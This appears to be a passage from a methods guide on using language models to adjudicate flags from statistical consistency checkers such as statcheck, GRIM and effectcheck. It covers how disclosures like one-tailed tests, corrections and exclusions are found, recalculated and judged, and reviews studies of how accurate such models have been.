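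A disclosure can also concern the wrong sample. Suppose the 30 people in the music group of Study 2 rated their concentration in whole numbers, with a reported mean of 3.46. GRIM flags this because the nearest possible means for 30 people are 3.43 and 3.47. A footnote states that two people in the group did not return a questionnaire a week later. With 28 people, a mean of 3.46 is possible (97/28), so the footnote could explain the flag, but only if the concentration rating was part of the later questionnaire. If people gave the rating on the day of the memory test, the footnote is irrelevant. The 58 degrees of freedom show that all 60 people were in the memory test, which makes missing data on that day less likely but does not rule out a skipped question.

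Sometimes a paper doesn't describe its design clearly enough to choose a formula. In such cases *effectcheck*, an R package that checks effect sizes as well as p-values, recomputes effect sizes under every plausible design and lists its assumptions. An adjudicator could do the same with an unresolved flag, to show a human reader which interpretation of the design would make the reported numbers consistent.

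### Reading context before or after the flag

A program can consult the model while it extracts results from the paper or after a checker has flagged something. During extraction, the model labels each result as one-tailed, two-tailed or corrected, and the checker uses the matching formula, so it never flags a benign discrepancy. If the program waits, the checker applies its usual assumptions to every result, and the model reviews only the flags.

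The model has much less to do if it searches only after statcheck flags a result. Across the eight psychology journals that Nuijten and colleagues studied, statcheck extracted about 15 results per article and flagged about 1.5 of them. Searching the whole paper carefully is practical for one or two flags, but doing so for every result would take about ten times as much computation.

Mistakes are also easier to find afterwards when the model reviews existing flags, because every dismissal leaves a record with the original mismatch and the quoted disclosure. If the model instead wrongly labels a real error as a one-tailed test during extraction, the result passes the check and leaves no flag to review. The model may also label a correct two-tailed result as one-tailed and create a false flag.

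The model receives the mismatch before it searches for an explanation, which may bias it towards answers that would resolve the mismatch and lead it to dismiss real errors. A program might reduce this risk by having the model identify the one-tailed tests before giving it the recomputed p-value.

### Segments, retrieved passages or the whole paper

Giving the model only the flagged sentence and a few sentences around it takes the least compute. This works when "one-tailed" appears beside the result, but it misses a general statement about one-tailed tests in the methods section.

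Retrieval searches more of the paper. *DeepSciVerify* (2026), a system that checks whether cited papers support the claims made about them, uses a common form of it. The system splits a paper into chunks, converts the claim and each chunk into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the chunks whose numbers are most similar to the claim's. A statistical flag makes a poor query for this kind of search, because "t(58) = 1.80, p = .039" has little in common with a sentence that might explain it, such as "we expected chatter to harm recall". Descriptions of possible disclosures would make better queries.

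Retrieval is also poorly suited to questions of scope, because these usually depend on several passages. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on questions about long texts, and required them to cite the lines that supported each answer or reply "NA" if the text contained no answer. Retrieval was much better at finding at least one relevant passage than at finding all of them. It also stripped passages of information about the document they came from. In the memory paper, a retriever might return the sentence about the one-tailed test without the heading "Study 1", and the model would have no reason to reject it.

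In some of their tests, Banerjee and colleagues put the paper's title and abstract back around the retrieved passages and marked the gaps between them. An adjudicator should do the same and also restore the section headings, which usually show which study a passage belongs to. Banerjee and colleagues' evidence against retrieval is weaker than their title suggests. In the experiment with news articles, the models that read long texts were always given the relevant articles, while the retriever had to find them among 609. Even with the full text, models often cited incomplete evidence when an answer depended on two separate facts.

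Retrieval is easier within a single article. *Scan or Index?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 ways of selecting up to five passages from a document, using questions about 264 research articles in which human readers had marked the text that supported each answer. An ordinary similarity search recovered 90.4% of that text, and methods that used a model to choose the passages recovered 96% or more. But the median article had only 11 passages of about 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so five passages could cover nearly half of it. At that length, a program gains little by leaving text out and can give the model the whole article.

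An adjudicator that scans a long supplement in rounds may read a disclosure in the first round and discard it before reaching a verdict. Terven and colleagues also used textbooks with hundreds of passages, and had models scan every passage and then narrow the selection over several rounds. In the scans that a model called Jev completed, the share of relevant text still selected fell from 100% at the start to 93.2% in the final five passages.

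Giving the model a whole article can also have a drawback. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, a study by Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu presented at the Peer Review Congress, compared full articles with short excerpts on a related task, deciding whether a citation accurately represented the article it cited. In one version, the model received the citation, the surrounding paragraph and the full cited article. In the other, one program retrieved the 50 most relevant sentences from the article, a second program selected the best five, and the model judged the citation from those.

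The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 69% of the time whether it was given the full article or five sentences from it, but it made different mistakes. It found 55 of the 220 inaccurate citations (25%) with the full article and 113 (51%) with five sentences. Since overall accuracy was the same, with five sentences it must also have wrongly rejected roughly 58 additional citations that were accurate.

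At least two explanations are plausible. The model may accept a citation too easily when it reads a full article, because more sentences look like support for the claim. It may also reject a citation too easily when it reads only five sentences, because they may omit the passage that supports the claim. A model that judges consistency flags faces the same risks. It has more material with which to excuse a real error if it reads the whole paper, and it may miss a disclosure that explains the inconsistency if it reads only a few excerpts. Sarol and colleagues preferred the excerpts because the model found more errors with them, which makes sense for screening but would be a poor reason if false accusations were the greater concern.

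The researchers ran the comparison between November 2024 and January 2025, and later models handle long texts better. The human verdicts used as a reference were also not very reliable, since two annotators' agreement on whether citations were accurate was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore have been defensible.

In later work, models still overlooked things in full papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on papers about microbes and cancer. The models often missed contradictions that a human evaluator had found. They did considerably better when given only the sections that contained the contradictions, and two of them then found contradictions that the human had missed. The researchers attributed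 the misses to limits on how much text the models could handle at once. But supplying only those sections also narrowed the search, which may account for some of the improvement.

People have similar trouble. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research in which readers struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting statements were far apart.

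The strongest recent models still have trouble locating and combining evidence in long documents. For *SciDocBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 124 questions that require models to locate evidence, check consistency or combine information in scientific papers. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 5, scored 62.6 out of 100, and locating evidence was among the remaining weaknesses. The score understates how well models handle ordinary questions, because the researchers had removed any question that four earlier models all answered correctly. *XL-DocBench* (2026) tested systems on professional documents of up to 2,303 pages and found that they struggle to combine evidence from several pages, which 72.6% of its questions require.

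None of these studies used statistical flags, but together they favor a search in two stages. The model first reads the whole paper and lists every statement about one-tailed tests, corrections and exclusions, along with the heading it appears under. In a separate query, the model is given the flagged result, the listed statements and the passages that determine their scope, and is asked whether any of the statements covers the result. The first stage avoids relying on a similarity search, and the second directs the model to a few sentences it might otherwise overlook. The main weakness of this approach is that a disclosure missed in the first stage never reaches the second.

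### When part of the paper is missing

A program may fail to find a disclosure that is in the paper. "No disclosure found" is therefore stronger evidence that none exists when the program could read more of the paper.

If 40 of 100 flags have a valid disclosure somewhere and the program has the complete papers, a search that finds 90% of disclosures turns up 36. Of the 64 flags left, four (6%) have an explanation that the model missed, so upholding a remaining flag is usually right. If half of the disclosures are in supplements that the program could not download, the search still finds 90% of those in the available text, but that is only 18. Of the 82 flags left, 22 (27%) have an explanation, and the model will wrongly accuse the authors in those 22 cases if it upholds all 82.

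The model should list what it searched and what it could not open. It can still resolve some flags when a supplement is missing. If the authors write in the main text that all tests in Study 2 were two-tailed, the supplement is unlikely to justify a halved p-value. If they refer readers to the supplement for analysis details, the model should leave the flag unresolved until it can read the supplement.

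Damaged tables are harder to notice because the extracted text may show no sign that anything is missing. Software that converts a PDF to plain text can run a table's columns together, separate the note from the table or lose the superscript letter that links the note to a row. The model may then find a note such as "ᵃ Bonferroni-adjusted" but be unable to determine which p-values it describes, so the flag should stay unresolved until someone checks the original page.

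A document's format affects model performance even when the content is the same. Wu and colleagues gave models each paper either as page images or as extracted text with the figures and tables in place. For 10 of the 13 models, changing the format affected scores more than switching the questions between English and Chinese. *RIGOURATE* assessed tables and figures separately from the text, using only models that process images. An adjudicator can likewise examine a page image whenever a flag or disclosure involves a table. The 90% to 99% recovery rates for research articles in *Scan or Index?* provide little evidence about this problem, because Terven and colleagues excluded questions whose evidence was in tables or images.

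The unresolved verdict is useful only if the model gives it for specific reasons. A model that returned it for every difficult flag would make few mistakes but leave people to resolve all of those flags. If the model has to name the missing document or the ambiguous phrase, overuse of the verdict is easier to detect, and the human reader knows where to start.

### What metacheck does with context

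Metacheck is a working tool with many of the parts such an adjudicator would need. *Check Research Outputs for Best Practices*, by DeBruine, Mesquida and colleagues, describes it as an R package that checks research papers with text search, R code and optional language model queries. Metacheck converts PDFs into a structured file that records the section and paragraph of every sentence. Users then run modules that each check one thing, such as whether the authors shared their data or reported exact p-values. *A Modular Approach to Research Quality* (2025), by Research Transparency Check, the project that develops metacheck, presents the tool as a way to relieve human reviewers, not replace them.

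The consistency-check module, stat_check, runs statcheck's functions. For each result, it returns the recomputed p-value, the sentence, the section heading and whether statcheck found a one-tailed keyword. *Modules*, a documentation page by Scienceverse, the group behind metacheck, describes an optional language-model step for the power-analysis module but none for stat_check, so stat_check collects some context for a flag but leaves the user to interpret it.

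One false alarm on the page came from a paper in *Psychological Science*. The paper reported t(248.4) = 2.01, p = .023, and statcheck recomputed the p-value as .046. The result came from an equivalence test, which asks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. Researchers usually do this with two one-tailed tests, one against an upper limit and one against a lower limit, so the printed value was correct. The keyword column contained "false". The flagged sentence does not contain "one-tailed", but it compares the result with limits of −0.35 and 0.35 and gives a 90% confidence interval, which is typical of equivalence tests. A model familiar with the method could recognize it from that sentence alone.

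The module may also search for the keyword in too little text. Scienceverse reports that checking 250 papers involves more than 27,000 sentences, which suggests that metacheck passes statcheck one sentence at a time. If so, the keyword column refers only to the flagged sentence. The module would then not excuse a result in Study 2 because of a remark about Study 1, but it would also miss a statement in the methods section that applies to both studies.

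The module flagged 151 results in those 250 papers. For nine of these results, the recomputed p-value was about double the printed one and the difference changed whether the result was significant. These nine are good places to look for one-tailed tests. But the filter is too narrow to serve as a rule because it leaves out the equivalence test, where both p-values are below .05. One of the nine is F(1, 361) = 3.59, p = .029. An F-test with a first degree of freedom of 1 is equivalent to a two-tailed t-test, so a one-tailed version is possible, but a model would still have to check whether the authors intended one.

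Metacheck's other functions could supply the missing steps. One expands a flagged sentence to its paragraph or section, and another sends text to a language model and returns the answer in fixed fields. The package can also retrieve preregistrations and files from the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where researchers store study materials. If a request fails, the function returns an empty result and a reason, such as "forbidden" or "not found". A program can therefore distinguish a project with no files from one it could not open, which it must do before deciding whether to uphold a flag or leave it unresolved.

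DeBruine and colleagues recommend minimal reasoning effort for the package's own model queries, because these extract information from text already in the prompt and don't require several steps of inference. Anyone who builds an adjudicator from these parts would need to reconsider that default, since deciding whether a disclosure covers a flagged test often does require several steps. The package also has functions for comparing a module's output with hand-coded answers, but they treat each supplied text as a separate paper, so a test set of single sentences couldn't measure how well the adjudicator judges which tests a disclosure covers. Scienceverse still labels metacheck as alpha software and warns users that its rates of false positives and false negatives are unknown.

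## Testing an explanation by recalculating the result

A disclosure can apply to the flagged test without explaining the flag. Suppose the sleeping-pill researchers write that all their tests are one-tailed and report t(30) = 1.96, p = .049. The two-tailed p-value is .059 and the one-tailed value is .030, so the reported value is wrong either way and the flag is correct. An adjudicator can catch such cases by recalculating the result with the procedure the paper describes.

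The language model reads the paper and supplies a parameter, such as the number of tails or the number of tests in a correction. Ordinary code puts that parameter into a formula and compares the result with the printed number. The code gives the same answer every time, and anyone who doubts a verdict can run it again.

Pleunes built a version of statcheck that works this way. For each result, GPT-4o-mini fills in eight fields, including the type of test, the statistic, the degrees of freedom, the printed p-value, the number of tails and the ε of any sphericity correction. It is instructed to assume a two-tailed test unless the paper explicitly reports a one-tailed test. A Python program then calculates the range of p-values that rounding allows.

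The code must use the numbers exactly as printed in the paper, and passing them as text keeps the trailing zeros. Pleunes's script missed one real error because Python treated a statistic ending in two zeros, such as 4.00, as if it had one decimal. That made the rounding range too wide, so the wrong p-value fell inside it. Pleunes has since fixed the problem.

### Recalculating p-values

For a one-tailed test, the code halves the two-tailed p-value, or subtracts that half from one if the effect is in the opposite direction to the prediction. Authors often leave out the minus sign, so the code can't rely on the reported statistic for the direction. Suppose the researchers predicted longer sleep, but people on the real pill slept less, and the paper reports t(30) = 1.96, p = .030. Halving the two-tailed p-value of .059 reproduces the printed value, but the correct one-tailed value is .970.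 The model therefore has to supply the prediction and the two group averages as well as the number of tails. Pleunes's script can't make this check because none of its eight fields records the predicted direction.

The same formula works for an F-test whose first degree of freedom is 1, because F is then the square of *t*. Pleunes came across a paper that reported "F(1, 53) = 2.91, one-tailed". The square root of 2.91 is 1.71, which gives a two-tailed p-value of .094 and a one-tailed value of .047.

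When authors have multiplied a p-value under the Bonferroni correction, the code multiplies the recomputed p-value by the stated number of tests and caps the result at 1. For example, t(30) = 2.75 gives a p-value of .010, so a disclosed correction for three tests explains a printed .030 but not a printed .040, which would need four tests. Some authors say only that they compared every pair of groups. With *k* groups, that is k(k − 1)/2 tests, or three tests for three groups and six for four.

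Pleunes's script, like statcheck, recomputes the p-value without this correction, so it may flag a benign discrepancy. Pleunes suggests adding other corrections later, which would require a field for the number of tests.

For a sphericity correction, the code multiplies both degrees of freedom by ε and recomputes the p-value from the same *F*. Take F(2, 40) = 3.50 from an experiment with three conditions:

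| ε | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 2 and 40 | .040 |
| .75 | 1.5 and 30 | .055 |
| .50 | 1 and 20 | .076 |

With *k* conditions, ε is at least 1/(k − 1), which is .50 here, so no sphericity correction can raise the p-value above .076. If the paper reports p = .090, a correction can't explain it, even if the paper never states ε.

The code also has to avoid correcting a result twice. If a paper gives ε = .75 and prints F(1.5, 30) = 3.50, the degrees of freedom already include the correction. Pleunes's script applies ε only when both degrees of freedom are whole numbers, so it leaves this result unchanged. The rule could fail at ε = .50, because the corrected degrees of freedom would be 1 and 20, which are also whole numbers. Checking the number of conditions resolves the ambiguity. Three conditions give an uncorrected first degree of freedom of 2, so a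 printed 1 must already include the correction.

### Recalculating means

GRIM flags a mean of 6.02 from 30 people who each answered one question. If each person answered two questions, the code divides the total by the number of people times the number of questions, which is 60. A total of 361 then gives 361/60 = 6.017, which rounds to 6.02. If the paper discloses a two-item scale, that would explain the flag.

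This explanation is easy to overlook. Pleunes reports that GRIM's inventors once wrongly judged the means from a correctly described multi-item measure to be impossible. Brown, one of the two inventors, warned Pleunes by e-mail that software that fails to detect such measures will produce many false positives. Pleunes's automated GRIM test has this weakness. Early attempts to make the model recognize multi-item scales failed, so the script assumes that each person answered only one question.

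To check whether exclusions explain a flag, the code repeats the test with the smaller sample. Dropping people cannot explain a mean of 6.02 from a group of 30, because no sample smaller than 40 can produce that mean. If scores are whole numbers, a mean above 6 requires a total at least one point higher than six times the number of people. That one point raises the mean to 6.04 with 28 people and to 6.03 with 35. With 40 people, a total of 241 gives 6.025, which some software rounds down to 6.02 and some rounds up to 6.03.

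### Accidental fits

A recalculated result that fits the reported one is strong evidence for an explanation only if a wrong number would rarely fit as well. A reported "p < .05" is a weak test, as it is with statcheck's keyword rule, because the one-tailed reading fits every result with a two-tailed p-value between .05 and .10. An exact p-value is a stricter test, but it still can't distinguish a legitimate one-tailed test from a two-tailed test mistakenly reported with the one-tailed value, since both give the same number.

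An adjudicator that is free to choose the parameter can match many more p-values. In the earlier example, t(30) = 2.75 with a p-value of .010, an adjudicator that can assume any number of tests from two to ten can explain every two-decimal p-value from .02 to .10. With three decimals and an allowance for rounding, it can explain 20 of the 90 values from .011 to .100. If the paper states that there were three tests, only .030 fits. Similarly, an adjudicator that can choose ε for F(2, 40) = 3.50 can explain any printed p-value from .040 to .076.

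Trying several kinds of explanation makes it more likely that at least one will fit a wrong number by coincidence. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, ten of them have a 1 − .95¹⁰ = 40% chance of producing at least one fit. The adjudicator then has the same multiple-testing problem that led the authors to use a Bonferroni correction.

The risk for means is easier to count. A mean printed to two decimals has 100 possible endings, from .00 to .99. With 30 people and one question, 30 of these can occur and GRIM flags the other 70. If wrong means have evenly spread decimals, the number of endings that an explanation clears shows how often it will fit by accident:

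| Claim about a mean from 30 people | Impossible endings cleared, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| One person excluded | 20 |
| Two people excluded | 22 |
| Two questions per person | 30 |
| One or two people excluded, number not stated | 38 |
| One to five people excluded, number not stated | 58 |
| Three questions per person | 60 |
| Four or more questions per person | 70 |

Suppose 100 flagged means, each from a group of 30, come with passages that seem to describe a two-item scale. For 50 of them, the passage is about the right measure and the mean is correct. For the other 50, the passage is about a different measure and the mean is wrong. All of the first 50 will pass a recalculation with two items, and so will about 21 of the second 50. About 30% of the roughly 71 means that pass are therefore real errors. If the passages described four-item scales, all 100 means would pass and half would be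 errors.

Real mistakes may not spread evenly, because people mistype some digits more often than others and copy numbers from neighbouring rows, so the table is best read as a guide to how selective each claim is. It also shows that GRIM cannot test the mean of a four-item scale with 30 people, since 120 answers allow every two-decimal ending. If the paper clearly describes such a scale, the adjudicator should dismiss the flag, which depended on a false assumption of one question per person. But it should record the mean as untested, since any number would have passed the recalculation.

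### How effectcheck records its assumptions

*effectcheck*, which the psychologist Gilad Feldman maintains, tries several explanations for each effect size and reports which one fits. *Introduction to effectcheck* works through the example t(28) = 2.21, p = .035, d = 0.80. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Calculating *d* from *t* and its degrees of freedom requires knowing the study's design. For two separate groups, the formula is d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes.

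| Assumed design | Recomputed *d* |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups of 15 | 0.81 |
| Two separate groups of 1 and 29 | 2.25 |
| 29 people measured twice | 0.41 |

The printed 0.80 is within the package's tolerance of 0.02 for the first design, so the result passes. The package still rates the uncertainty as high, and its output labels the matching value "equal group sizes assumed". The last row shows only one way to define *d* for people measured twice. Another definition also depends on the correlation between the two measurements, and effectcheck calculates it for ten correlations from .1 to .95. Each additional version makes it more likely that a wrong effect size will match one of them, so a reader needs to know which version matched.

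The output has separate columns for the version that matched, all the versions the package computed, the inferred design, the assumptions used, the reasons for uncertainty, and whether the choice of design was clear, ambiguous or highly ambiguous. An early README file for *effectcheck* gives the principle as "Always flag uncertainty and assumptions". For example, if a paper reports a confidence interval without its level, the package assumes 95% and flags the assumption.

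When a study's design is unclear, the package normally reduces an effect-size error to a warning. According to the manual, it does this only if the uncertainty could account for the mismatch, so the printed effect must lie within or close to the range of the computed versions. An effect that fits neither a separate-groups design nor a repeated-measures design remains an error. One user found two results among 148,984 that stayed errors despite a request for warnings. According to the manual, this behaviour is correct and the fault was missing documentation.

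The package treats missing minus signs similarly. If a paper reports r = .74 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to −0.30, the correlation lies outside its own interval but −.74 lies inside, so a lost minus sign is a plausible explanation. The package flags the result without changing the number. A 2025 article by Chan and Feldman printed r = .70 with an interval from 0.73 to 0.76. Neither .70 nor −.70 lies inside that interval, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

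In a recent *effectcheck* bug, the parameter came from the number under test. The bug affected Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test for groups with unequal variances. The test's degrees of freedom can be far below the number of people, so the sample size can't be calculated from them alone. The release notes for *effectcheck* version 0.7.17 give an example in which a text states N = 300 and reports t(150.2) = 0.24. With equal groups, *d* is 2 × 0.24/√300 = 0.028, so the paper should report 0.03.

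The previous version rejected the stated sample size of 300 as too large for the degrees of freedom and used the printed *d* to help choose another. If the paper printed the correct 0.03, the program used a sample size of 256 and reported that it could not fully verify the result, but if the paper printed an incorrect 0.04, it used 152 and passed the result. Version 0.7.17 keeps the stated sample size if it reproduces the printed *d*, and lists it as an assumption. It still replaces the stated size if the mismatch is larger than tolerance and rounding allow.

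A printed 0.04 still passes, because it differs from 0.028 by less than the tolerance of 0.02. According to the release notes, a stricter tolerance would flag correct values, since different formulas for *d* and rounding can produce anything from about 0.017 to 0.039 in this case. The notes describe a pass for very small effects as "not contradicted". An adjudicator could usefully adopt the same wording for any recalculation that many other numbers would also have passed.

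Using effectcheck as the code part of an adjudicator would require working around its settings. It assumes two-tailed tests by default. The one-tailed option applies to every result in a call, so the adjudicator should submit only the results disclosed as one-tailed when using it. A setting meant to include the direction of an effect in the verdict currently does nothing. *effectcheck 0.2.3* lists support for Greenhouse-Geisser degrees of freedom, which are used in sphericity corrections, among the early changes. *Introduction to effectcheck* warns that the package has not been fully validated and that users should verify its results independently.

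### When a recalculation justifies dismissal

An adjudicator should dismiss a flag only if it can quote a disclosure, the disclosure covers the flagged result, and the disclosed parameter reproduces the printed number. Each requirement catches errors that the others let through:

| Printed result | Disclosure in the paper | Covers the result? | Fits? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t(38) = 2.20, p = .017, in Study 1 | Study 1 used a one-tailed test | Yes | Yes | Dismiss |
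| t(58) = 1.80, p = .039, in Study 2 | Study 1 used a one-tailed test | No | Yes | Uphold |
| t(30) = 1.96, p = .049 | All tests are one-tailed | Yes | No | Uphold |
| Mean of 6.02 from 30 people | Two of the 30 did not answer | Yes | No | Uphold |
| F(2, 40) = 3.50, p = .055 | Greenhouse-Geisser correction, ε not stated | Yes | For some ε | Unresolved |

The verdicts to uphold apply only if the adjudicator has searched all the relevant material and found no other disclosure. The first two rows apply only if the effects ran in the predicted direction.

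The parameter must come from the quotation. Otherwise the model could find a sentence about a Bonferroni correction, work out which number of tests gives the printed p-value, and return that number as if the paper had stated it. The quotation would be real and the recalculated p-value would match, but the number of tests would be a guess. A simple program can guard against this by checking that the quoted text contains the parameter. Where the number of tests follows from the number of groups, the program can check the quotation for the number of groups and calculate the number of tests from it.

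If explaining a flag takes two adjustments, the paper needs to disclose both. A p-value of .010 could appear in print as .015 if the authors halved it for a one-tailed test and then multiplied it by three to correct for multiple comparisons. If the paper states only the correction, the adjudicator has no basis for assuming a one-tailed test as well, even though it would make the numbers fit.

A recalculation may also fail because the model copied a parameter incorrectly. Before upholding the flag, the program should check the parameter against the quotation. It can correct a copying mistake, such as an ε of .57 entered as .75, but it shouldn't search for another value merely because the first one failed. Accidental matches are common when the program is free to choose among values.

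When a paper reports a correction but not its size, the code can still calculate the range of possible results. A p-value of .090 for F(2, 40) = 3.50 lies outside the range for any sphericity correction, so the adjudicator can uphold the flag. A value of .055 lies inside it, so the adjudicator should leave the flag unresolved and record that ε, the correction factor, is missing. This rule is cautious, so people will have to settle some benign discrepancies themselves. If avoiding false accusations is a higher priority, a project could dismiss these flags and record that it assumed a value for ε.

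The evidence for dismissing a flag can be weak even when it includes a quotation, scope and fit. If the paper reports "p < .05" or uses a four-item scale, almost any relevant number would have fitted the explanation, so the dismissal depends entirely on whether the model read the paper correctly. A person should check these dismissals first. The code can identify them by counting how many other printed values would have fitted the same explanation, and can store that count with the verdict.

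## How accurate adjudicator models have been

No published trial seems to have tested an adjudicator model on flags raised by statcheck or GRIM and scored its verdicts against human ones. A small trial could use the 60 flags from statcheck's validity study, each of which has a hand-checked verdict. For now, the evidence comes from studies of related tasks.

Pleunes had models re-extract statistics from papers, along with the details that determine which formula applies. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used one model to find errors in papers and a second to discard false positives. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, had models judge existing flags, just as an adjudicator does, but the flags were for software bugs.

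### Reading tails and corrections along with the test

Pleunes's version of statcheck gives GPT-4o-mini an article in 500-word segments that overlap by eight words. The model fills in eight fields for each test, of which the number of tails and the ε of any sphericity correction require the most judgement about context. Pleunes ran the script three times on each article and kept the most frequent output. The three runs together cost about two cents per article.

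The test articles came from the hand-checked sample that statcheck's developers had used in 2017. Pleunes excluded eight of the 48 because their HTML versions lacked tables with relevant results. The hand check had found 869 results in the remaining 40 articles, and the script found 805 of them. Most of the 64 it missed had no printed p-value to check, and it overlooked only 13. Even if it had found nothing in the eight excluded articles, it would have found 72% of the results in the full sample, compared with 61% for statcheck.

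| Scoring | Real errors flagged | Real errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 53 | 1 | 11 | 83% |
| Strict (p = .000 counts as an error) | 60 | 1 | 4 | 94% |
| Gross inconsistencies only | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% |

Statcheck had found 34 real errors among the results it could extract, and the hand check found no others there. If both studies judged errors in the same way, at least 20 of the 54 real errors in Pleunes's set were in results that statcheck never extracted. That is close to the total of about 22 that Schmidt's estimate implied for all the unextracted results in the sample.

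Seven of the 11 false alarms were p-values printed as .000. In three others the model had copied the wrong sign, for example ">" where the paper had "<", and in one it had labelled a one-tailed test as two-tailed. The script's precision was 83%, compared with 60% for statcheck with its keyword rule. On the strict scoring, the script reached 94% and statcheck with the rule 98%. These two strict figures are hard to tell apart, because with 64 flags the margin of error on the script's figure runs from about 85% to 98%.

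Most of the difference on the main scoring comes from Huynh-Feldt corrections, which caused 11 of statcheck's 26 false alarms and none of the script's. The model may have avoided these false alarms by reading ε correctly, which would be good evidence for using it as an adjudicator. But Pleunes describes such corrections as rare in the 40 articles and does not count how many ε values the model extracted. The excluded articles may instead have contained most of the cases.

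The evidence on one-tailed tests is limited for a similar reason. Pleunes concludes that the script identifies tails well, since only one misidentified tail led to a false alarm in 805 results. But nearly all of those tests were probably two-tailed, so a program that always answered "two" would also be right almost every time. Pleunes doesn't report the share of one-tailed tests that the model recognised, which would be more useful. As Pleunes acknowledges, a wrong tail also goes unnoticed when the printed p-value fits both readings, as in t(30) = 2.75, p < .05.

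The table leaves out one mistake. The script flagged the earlier example of "F(1, 53) = 2.91, one-tailed" as a gross inconsistency, although its one-tailed p-value is below .05. The hand-checked file had recorded this result as a *t*-value, so the script's version matched nothing in the file and Pleunes excluded it from the accuracy figures. The output doesn't show whether the model missed "one-tailed" or the code ignored it for F-tests. The disclosure was in the same sentence as the result, where it is easiest to find.

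The model usually didn't receive disclosures further away, because a 500-word segment from the results section seldom includes the paragraph on statistical analysis. The prompt also limited which nearby disclosures the model could use. Pleunes describes the script as covering both Huynh-Feldt and Greenhouse-Geisser corrections, but the prompt tells the model to extract ε only when the paper mentions Huynh-Feldt. If the model followed this instruction, the script would still flag a correct Greenhouse-Geisser result printed with its original degrees of freedom. In the developers' counts, Greenhouse-Geisser was by far the most common correction to cause a flag.

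The script therefore shows that a small, cheap model from 2024 can extract significance tests from prose with few mistakes. It provides much less evidence on whether the model can recognise a benign discrepancy, because the study contains few known cases and doesn't count them separately.

### Why the GRIM version did so much worse

For GRIM, Pleunes used the larger GPT-4o and segments of 1,000 words with an overlap of 200. The model had to extract each mean and its sample size only if the data were whole numbers, and give a short reason for believing that they were. The code then discarded samples too large for GRIM and tested the rest. Pleunes ran this script once per article because repeated runs gave varying output without improving it.

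The test set was 40 articles from *Psychological Science* that Brown and Heathers had checked by hand for the original GRIM paper. Thirty of the articles contained means that GRIM can test, and Brown and Heathers had marked 61 means as inconsistent. The script flagged 117 means, but only 20 of these were among the 61, so it found 33% of the marked means, and 17% of its flags matched a mark. Brown told Pleunes that he and Heathers had probably missed some inconsistent means, so a few of the other 97 flags may be right, but Pleunes found that the model had often treated continuous measurements as whole numbers.

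The model has to find more information elsewhere in the paper to check a reported mean than to check a reported significance test. The significance test is missing only the number of tails, which is nearly always two. To check a mean, the model needs both the sample size and the type of data, and it can't safely assume the type because psychology papers often report reaction times and other measurements that can take any value.

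A wrong guess about the data type is also very likely to produce a flag. GRIM rejects 70 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings for a mean of 30 whole numbers, so if a model wrongly submits ten means of 30 continuous measurements, the test will flag about seven. This helps explain why the false flags came in clusters. Five articles in which Brown and Heathers had marked nothing accounted for 62 of the 97 unmatched flags, and 12 of those 62 were in one article with no GRIM-testable means.

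The script missed 41 of the marked means. Of these, 22 were in tables that had not converted properly to text, four were percentages, which the script was not designed to read, and eight were simply overlooked. The other seven matter most for an adjudicator, because the model extracted them with the wrong sample size and the code then passed them as consistent. All seven were in a single article with 12 marked means. Correct code can therefore pass a real error if the model supplies a plausible but wrong parameter, and one mistake about group sizes can hide several errors.

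The prompt may have caused some of these errors. When a paper doesn't state a sample size clearly, the prompt lets the model calculate it as a t-test's degrees of freedom plus one. That is correct for one group measured twice but not for two separate groups. The sleeping-pill study reported t(30) for two groups of 16, so GRIM should use 16 for each group, but the prompt's rule gives 31.

The larger model did worse, so model size can't explain the difference between the two scripts. The difference probably reflects how far apart the necessary facts are and how much the model has to infer. Deciding whether a disclosure covers a flagged test is more like the GRIM task, because both require connecting statements from different parts of a paper. Newer models have replaced both of the ones Pleunes used, and they can handle whole papers, so papers no longer need to be split into segments. Nobody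 seems to have repeated the GRIM task with them.

The written reasons did not safeguard against errors, because the model gave one for every mean it submitted, including those that were unsuitable for GRIM. A reader who saw only the output would have had a justification for each of the 117 flags.

### A second model pass over suspected errors

Bianchi and colleagues built a checker for papers on artificial intelligence. GPT-5 first reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table. In a second pass, GPT-5 checks each item, removes those it considers false and marks those that could affect the paper's results. The second pass is close to an adjudicator, except that the items it checks come from a language model instead of a fixed formula.

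To measure precision, the researchers randomly sampled 60 papers in which the checker had marked at least one potentially serious mistake. They judged all 316 suspected mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The confirmed mistakes include the kind of mismatch an adjudicator would assess, such as a paper that reported 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

False alarms often came from faulty text extraction. One paper gave an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The conversion software dropped the square root, and the checker flagged the resulting 1/n as an error. The second pass evidently failed to remove this false alarm, and it could not have detected the fault if it used the same converted text. In another case, the checker rejected a symbol because papers usually use different letters for that quantity, ignoring the authors'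 explicit definition.

The researchers measured recall, the share of real errors found, by planting errors in copies of five of their own papers. They made three copies of each paper and put six errors in every copy, 90 in total. Over three runs, the checker caught an average of 60%. It caught 67% of the errors in mathematics, 62% of those in tables and figures, 56% of those in ordinary text and 54% of wrong cross-references.

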